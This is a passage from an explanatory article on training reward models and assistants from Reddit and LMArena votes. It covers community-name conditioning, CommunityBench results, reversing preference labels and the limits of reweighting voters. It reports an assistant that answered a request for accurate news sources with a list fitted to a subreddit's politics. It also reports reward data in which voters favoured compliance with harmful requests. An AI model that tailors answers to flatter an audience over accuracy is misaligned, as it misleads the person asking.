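Adding the community's name improved the reward models by about one percentage point at most. The assistants seem to have benefited more, but GPT-4, which judged their answers, was also given the name and may have favored answers that fit a stereotype of the community.

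Human raters gave the method more modest support. For each of 239 questions from eight subreddits, three raters predicted which of two answers would get more upvotes. They chose the named assistant's answer 46.5% of the time and the unnamed one's 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The named assistant did best in r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%), while the results for history were mixed. Only 58% of the raters used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally, and the others prepared by browsing it for a few minutes. Both assistants were also weak by current standards. Of the named assistant's answers, 14.2% were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one rater, compared with 18.8% of the unnamed one's.

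The community's name helped more when the question didn't reveal which community it came from. This fits the idea that a pooled model can partly infer from the wording whose taste to apply.

Naming the community doesn't reduce the audience effect, and may strengthen it. When someone in r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time, the assistant without the community's name gave a list that included CNN and *The New York Times*, while the one with the name gave a list that included *National Review* and Fox News. All three raters thought the community would prefer the second list, but the question was about accuracy. In r/AskWomen, the raters all preferred a quip about double standards to a flat condemnation. Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers and marginalize members who disagree with the majority.

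Developers can describe a community to a capable model instead of training one, but even the best model tested this way was wrong more often than right. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested 17 models on 12,149 examples from 6,919 subreddits. Each model received a profile of the community, a post and about four comments, and had to pick the comment the community preferred. The best, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time and GPT-4o 38.6%, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

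The models were much better at recognizing a community than at predicting its taste. Given a post, its comments and the split of the votes, GPT-4o named the right community 84.3% of the time. When Lin and Wei removed the votes, it kept about 92% of that accuracy, so it had mostly recognized the community from the subject or the language.

The models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, so a name or profile helps least with the small communities whose taste a general model is most likely to miss. Developers also still have to decide which community's taste to apply when, for example, someone asks an assistant about a sore knee.

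### What happens when developers reverse the labels?

If developers dislike a preference, they can find the pairs that express it and swap the winner and the loser. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena's data, where voters strongly disliked refusals. In many pairs, voters chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that correctly refused it.

The team ranked the pairs by how strongly they showed this feature, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the top pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data. With the original labels, the model chose the right answer on a safety test only 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labels reversed, it was right 46.2% of the time. Its results on other skills, including math and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. This is strong evidence that developers can correct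 a specific preference without collecting new data, though the corrected model still got more than half of the safety test wrong.

The same edit also changes which models seem best. LMArena ranks models by its users' votes, using a rating system borrowed from chess. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

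No published study appears to have tried this on Reddit's preference for jokes or anecdotes, but it probably wouldn't take many changes. In about 1,100 of 10,000 Reddit pairs, one comment would joke more and advise less than the other, and that comment would win about 567 times. Reversing 127 of those wins would cut its win rate from 51.5% to 40%. Its reward relative to the other comment would fall from about +0.06 to −0.41, which is enough for strong tuning to make such jokes rare.

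Choosing the 127 pairs would be harder for jokes than for cases where a model should have refused, because the safer answer in those cases is usually clear. A joke on Reddit may have beaten a comment that is wrong or useless, and reversing that label would teach the model to prefer the bad comment. Some jokes are also useful, like the earlier suggestion of lime marmalade. Because jokes tend to be short, reversing many of these labels could also teach the model to prefer long answers.

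A more cautious developer could delete the doubtful pairs. That removes the reward for jokes but, like deletion by moderators, doesn't teach the model to avoid them. Either way, the voters' other preferences remain, including any for slang or confident wording.

Developers can also ask people to correct what a model has inferred about them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system in which a person chooses between two options, such as two movies. The system then lists its inferences, for example that the person loves emotional depth, and the person can confirm, remove or change them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies, these corrections helped the model predict other choices. This approach lets people explain their own choices, but developers can't ask Reddit's voters whether they upvoted a comment for its joke or its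 advice, because the voters are anonymous and many voted years ago.

### Why can't developers reweight the voters?

Pollsters often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If 65% of the voters are men and the target population is half men and half women, each man's vote would count as 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, and each woman's as 0.5/0.35, or about 1.43. This requires knowing whether each vote came from a man or a woman.

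A Reddit score doesn't show how each group of users voted. Suppose 53% of voters prefer answer A, and we somehow know that 65% of all voters are men. Many different combinations of men's and women's preferences would produce that 53%.

| Men who prefer A | Women who prefer A | Observed result | Result with equal numbers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 67% | 27% | 53% | 47% |
| 60% | 40% | 53% | 50% |
| 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
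| 46% | 66% | 53% | 56% |

The correction could turn A's win into a loss, a tie or a larger win, depending on how men and women voted. The problem is worse for Reddit, because nobody publishes the proportion of men in each subreddit either.

Even the total number of votes is hidden. Lin and Wei note that a comment with a score of 5 may have 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. They estimated the missing totals using the share of upvotes on the post above the comment. This estimate is rough, because a popular post can have a divisive comment under it, and an exact count still wouldn't show who voted.

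Developers can do more with data that identifies the raters. Community Alignment gives each rater an ID and records their country, age, gender, education and politics. Movva and colleagues used it to find preferences that differ between groups and between individuals. Overall, raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference. The team used up to 16 of each person's conversations to adjust this one preference, which improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%.

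Even if Reddit released individual votes with voters' demographics, reweighting them would have limits. The women who vote in r/askengineers may not share the taste of women who never visit it, and giving their votes more weight can't supply the missing opinions. Voters also see how others have scored a post, so one group's votes may already reflect another's. Reweighting whole communities is easier, and Movva and colleagues in effect did so by taking at most 1,000 pairs from each. But that doesn't change the mix of voters within each community.

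A developer who wants a model to learn a different population's taste probably has to collect judgments from that population. Weller and Seppi did this on a small scale by paying people to judge jokes from r/Jokes, and described the difference from Reddit's taste as stark. Having the people an assistant will serve judge a few thousand SHP pairs could show where their taste differs from that of Reddit's voters, though paying for these judgments gives up some of the savings that made votes attractive.

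### Whose taste replaces the voters'?

Even if all of these methods worked perfectly, developers would still have to decide which preferences to keep, and they sometimes do so in a single sentence. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prompts a language model to predict which SHP answer readers would upvote. Its prompt fairly describes people as often upvoting answers for being helpful and relevant, or for being interesting and entertaining. A developer who wanted to reward only helpfulness would have to write their own definition of a helpful answer instead of asking the model to predict upvotes.

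Developers also make such decisions when they set the sizes of rewards. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) defines two rewards for Reddit comments. One gives 10 points to a comment that a model predicts will have a positive score, and the other takes 10 points from a toxic comment. If a developer added these rewards together, a popular toxic comment would get 0, the same as an unpopular harmless one. The developer would have to judge whether toxicity should count that much against popularity, because votes don't measure this.

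The best argument for overruling voters is that they were not the ones who needed help. A joke under a question about seeding raspberries may entertain thousands of people who don't need to seed any, but an assistant usually answers one person who does. Developers can also publish a rule against jokes that replace advice, and users can object to that rule, which they can't do with the unstated reasons behind upvotes.

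But a written rule may discard something valuable that nobody knows how to describe. Spangher and colleagues found that shared preferences were harder to put into words when they came from community votes than when they came from the decisions of editors, judges and other gatekeepers. When the team made its models rely more on written criteria, the models lost more of the preference that the criteria didn't capture. Models that also learned directly from the text agreed better with human judgments.

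This argument is stronger for fiction than for practical advice. The team could put into words at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, math, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in some other fields. The team also cautions that the remainder isn't necessarily experts' unspoken knowledge.

Developers seem to have a stronger case for intervening against jokes than against bluntness. A joke that replaces an answer gives the asker nothing to act on, whereas a blunt reply such as "throw that chicken out" may be exactly what the asker needs. Training a model to prefer gentler wording may also teach it to prefer vaguer warnings. Developers could test this by giving askers both versions and finding out later which one solved the problem, but they would still have to decide how much usefulness to give up for an answer that people enjoy reading.
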